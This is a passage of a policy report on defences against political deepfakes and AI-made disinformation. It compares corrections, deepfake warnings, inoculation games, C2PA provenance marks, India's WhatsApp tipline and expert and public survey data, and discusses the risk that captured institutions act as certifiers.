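As the earlier calculation about corrections showed, a denial helps only if the listener thinks the speaker is more likely to call a fake clip fake than a real one. No experiment seems to have tested the same correction from trusted and distrusted speakers across several countries. The closest is one from autumn 2022 with 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong.

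Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on their group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones from 1 to 4. The table shows how much each kind of post changed those ratings compared with a control group. A dash means the researchers reported no clear change.

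| Posts | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that blame a politician or outlet | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-checks that concentrate on the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on spotting false news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on spotting biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
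| Coverage that adds how rare misinformation is | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Fact-checks did best, and in the United States they were the only posts that improved discernment. In Poland no type of post clearly improved it, and ordinary coverage of misinformation made it worse.

The lost belief in true claims matters more than its size suggests. The American fact-check that blamed somebody lowered belief in false claims by about three times as much as belief in true ones. If 95 claims in every 100 that people see are true, the total loss is nearly six times the total gain, counting both kinds of mistake equally. (The fact-check that concentrated on the claim avoided this in the United States but not in Poland, so the difference between the two may be chance.)

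All the effects, harmful and beneficial, had gone when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), which followed British voters through the 2017 election, also found that corrections worked in the short term. A correction may therefore work if it is published two days before a vote, but probably not if it is published a month before.

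Fact-checks worked in Poland even though Poles had the least trust in institutions, averaging 2.3 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for Americans and 4.3 for people in Hong Kong. They worked a little less well in Poland than in the United States, and no intervention had a clear effect in Hong Kong. These results don't support the idea that corrections need a trusting public. But the Hong Kong sample was much younger than the others, and the reported spread of the Polish accuracy ratings is wider than a four-point scale allows, which suggests a coding error that could affect the trust score too.

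In Sudan, people often accuse fact-checkers of bias. Beam Reports, which Mohamed interviewed, also struggles to reach people. It is the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme, and false stories spread through households by word of mouth, beyond the reach of online corrections. Mohamed recommends putting fact-checks on television and radio and presenting them to communities in person. This would reach more people, but Sudan's national television has itself broadcast a fake, so the choice of channel matters.

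Broadcasters also have to decide whether to show the fake they are correcting. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake twice thought worse of her than those who watched it once, although they found it no more believable. A bulletin that replays a clip to debunk it may add to the damage.

### Warnings and training

Advance warnings look attractive where nobody trusts the authorities, because people can use them without believing any particular outlet. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested one on Americans in 2020. Text above a video told viewers that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. It didn't say that this video was fake.

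In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it, and they then rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference could be due to chance, but a helpful warning would have raised agreement more for the deepfake. The warning changed people's response bias but did not improve their discernment.

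The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. Of those who saw no warning about deepfakes, 24% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who were warned. The warning, though true, also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

The first experiment was a hard test of detection, though. The deepfake put the actor's own face over his own performance, with the same words, so viewers could only look for tiny visual flaws. A voter who sees a clip of a minister confessing to rigging an election can also ask who published it and whether it makes sense. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that training people to look at such context may work better than general warnings, and they don't claim that all information about deepfakes backfires.

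In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting deepfakes of politicians. The games are a form of inoculation, in which people practise on weakened examples of a trick so that they recognise it later. But Mohamed cites criticism that players become more doubtful in general without getting much better at telling true from false, and fears that such games could feed the habit in Sudan of calling everything AI.

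The European University Institute's *Addressing the risks of generative AI for democracy* (2025) reports that people's trust in election outcomes falls when electoral commissions acknowledge AI as a major threat. A commission that warns voters about AI therefore risks weakening the trust it will need when it has to debunk a particular fake.

### Labels and provenance marks

A label tells viewers that AI made a clip, usually because the maker admitted it or a platform detected it. A provenance mark records where a file came from. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, describe the main standard, C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed history of how the file was captured and changed. Altering the history breaks the signature, so a viewer can check whether a video came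 from a real camera or a generative model.

A digital signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed the file. The viewer still has to trust the camera maker or software company that holds the key. Most people will never check a signature themselves, so they also have to trust the platform that displays the result. Someone who thinks Meta works for the government gains little from a tick beside a video on Facebook.

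The marks are easy to lose, because anyone can strip the data from a file or film a screen with another camera. How strongly a missing mark suggests a fake then depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose a viewer gives a clip a 50% chance of being real, and no fake carries a valid mark. A missing mark lowers that chance only to 49% if 5% of genuine clips carry one, but to 9% if 90% do.

A missing mark becomes useful evidence of a fake only once nearly all cameras add marks, and by then it also counts against genuine recordings that have lost theirs. An official who secretly records a minister taking a bribe may remove the file's history to hide who made it. The minister could then use the missing mark to claim the recording is fake, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend. This matters most in countries with captured institutions, where leaks are often the only way for the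 public to learn about corruption.

No experiment seems to have tested provenance marks on a low-trust public, and Mohamed thinks such marks are not feasible in Sudan in the short term. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, but their experiment was in the United States and concerned text.

### India's WhatsApp tipline

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a WhatsApp tipline, a number to which people can forward suspicious messages. The unit's head explains the process in Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*.

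A user forwards an audio or video file, and a bot guides her through the process, offering short lessons on spotting synthetic media in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. The unit's staff then review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts. It publishes a report on its website. It also sends the report to the user, along with any fact-checks by its partners (12 media organisations in 2024). The unit judges only whether AI was involved, not whether the claim in the clip is true.

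The three-tool rule should protect genuine recordings well, but it may miss many fakes. Suppose the unit uses five tools that make mistakes independently. If each one wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, three or more will flag the same genuine clip less than 1% of the time. If each catches 80% of fakes, the rule passes 94% of them to the experts. But if background noise cuts each tool's detection rate to 40%, the rule passes on only 32%. Real tools probably make similar mistakes to one another, so the rule would be less reliable than this.

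Raina says detection tools struggle with AI speech mixed with music or other sounds. The audio recordings in Slovakia and Tamil Nadu were both noisy. Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* calls audio the most common kind of AI manipulation and the hardest to check. Tattle, which built the tipline's software, adds in *What is the DAU* (2026) that the tools can contradict each other.

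The unit received hundreds of different audio and video files around the 2024 election. Tattle's *Annual Report* says that more than 10,000 people, including fact-checkers in other countries, had used the tipline by February 2025. Even if all of them were ordinary Indian voters, they would make up about one in 50,000 of the country's WhatsApp users. The need for such checks has grown since. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that AI-made material accounted for about a fifth of the 1,067 fact-checks that BOOM, one of the unit's partners, published in 2025, roughly double the 2024 share.

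The unit doesn't seem to have published how long it takes to answer a query. Several rounds of checking must take some time, since AFP needed six hours for the Slovak recording with far fewer steps. Tattle has organised the unit's data for public release, so if the files include the dates of each query and report, researchers could work out the response times.

The tipline's last step relies on trust between relatives. A nephew who receives a report can forward it to the family group, where his relatives may believe him more readily than a newspaper. But Garimella and colleagues found hardly anyone in such groups challenging a false message, and nobody seems to have measured how often users forward the reports or whether relatives believe them. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?* lists Meta as a supporter, so the unit also depends on people's trust in its backers.

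The Indian government's rival service shows why the choice of certifier matters. By the end of 2025, the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit had received about 253,000 queries and set aside 72% of them because they didn't concern the central government. It checks the rest against official sources and then with the ministry concerned. That is sensible for a fake notice about pensions, but for a recording that incriminates a minister, it means asking the minister's own department whether the recording is real.

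*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* describes a defence that relies on existing trust in local people and needs no app. The World Health Organization handles false health claims by listening for rumours, answering them quickly, and having trusted local people repeat the answer. Loth and colleagues think this method would carry over to AI-written text, because it deals with how claims spread rather than how they were made. They offer no test of it on political deepfakes.

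### Whom Europeans want to check AI content

People's preferences give some idea of which certifiers they would accept. Vodafone's *New European Study Highlights Concerns Over Online Fake News and Democracy* (2025) summarises a February to April 2025 online survey of 12,086 people in twelve countries, including Finland, Poland, Hungary and Greece. Asked how to combat AI-made fake news, 45% chose traditional media, 43% AI detectors and 41% state regulation. heise online's *Europeans* adds that 31% chose media-literate users and only 14% already used a detector.

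The differences between regions only partly match differences in trust. Eastern Europeans trusted traditional media to debunk fakes less than Western Europeans did, as one would expect. But concern about fakes had made traditional media more important to Southern Europeans and less important to Northern Europeans, although Humprecht and colleagues found lower trust in news in the south. Perhaps people in high-trust countries already relied on the news and saw no reason to rely on it more.

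Support for EU rules on platforms and AI was strongest in Portugal, at 70%, and weakest in Poland, at 50%. To Vima's *Greeks trust in AI, view digital dialogue as an opportunity* reports that doubt about AI-made content ranged from 30% in Greece to 51% in Germany and Britain. Neither pattern shows which defences would work. Greeks may be more open to AI because they have heard fewer warnings, and people who ask for fact-checks may not believe them.

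### What experts would do first

Experts agree that most defences help but disagree on which should come first. For *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth and colleagues questioned 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the specialists' average rating of each defence, out of 7.

| Defence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Government regulation | 5.24 |
| Digital watermarking | 5.20 |
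| Media literacy | 5.07 |
| Platform enforcement | 4.91 |
| Technical detection | 4.57 |

When the experts had to choose, 30% called regulation the most effective defence and 15% called it the least effective. For media literacy, the figures were 26% and 24%. A third said that public-awareness tools mainly reach people who are already confident with technology.

*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier report on the same project, covered 21 experts, who rated detection at only about 3.4. If those 21 are among the 54, as the dates suggest, the other 33 must have averaged about 5.3. The ranking therefore seems to depend a lot on which experts answer, and only 12% of those invited did. Nine in ten of the 54 worked in Europe or North America, and none worked in Africa or Latin America. The survey didn't include fact-checking by news organisations, the option that Europeans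 chose most often.

### When an institution doesn't deserve trust

Many of these defences would work better if people trusted institutions more, but making higher trust the goal is risky because some institutions spread false or slanted information themselves. A campaign that persuaded Slovaks to trust their public broadcaster, STVR, would now help a broadcaster that the government has effectively captured. In India or Hungary, similar campaigns could mostly help whoever is in power.

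Political or business interests can capture the certifiers too. In 2023, the Slovak media regulator alerted platforms to copies of the fake Šimečka recording. According to the Reuters Institute, a 2025 restructuring brought in several members linked to the ruling parties or to the owner of a commercial television station. One of them has called the newspapers SME and Denník N and the news site Aktuality "the real disinformers". The fake recording smeared a Denník N reporter, so a future victim at that newspaper might have to ask this regulator for help.

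Defenders of trust reply that the aim should be for people to rely more on institutions that deserve trust and less on those that don't. Suppose half the public trusts an independent newspaper and half trusts a captured broadcaster. If a campaign raises both figures to 70%, 20 more people in every 100 believe the newspaper when it exposes a fake, but 20 more also believe the broadcaster when it falsely calls a genuine recording of a minister a fake. If trust in the newspaper instead rises to 70% while trust in the broadcaster falls to 30%, more people believe the true report and fewer believe the false one, although average trust is still 50%.

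By this standard, the fall in Slovaks' trust in STVR is good news. Its weekly audience has also shrunk by seven points since just before the reform. But Slovaks also have little trust in most other outlets, so they seem better at withdrawing trust from a captured broadcaster than at giving it to independent ones.

The weak point in the reply is that somebody has to decide which institutions deserve trust, and a government can try to control whoever decides. In 2025 the Slovak government defended its changes at STVR by saying they ensured objectivity. The safest defences therefore let people check for themselves, such as a full recording published beside the doctored clip, or several fact-checkers with different owners and politics who reach the same verdict.
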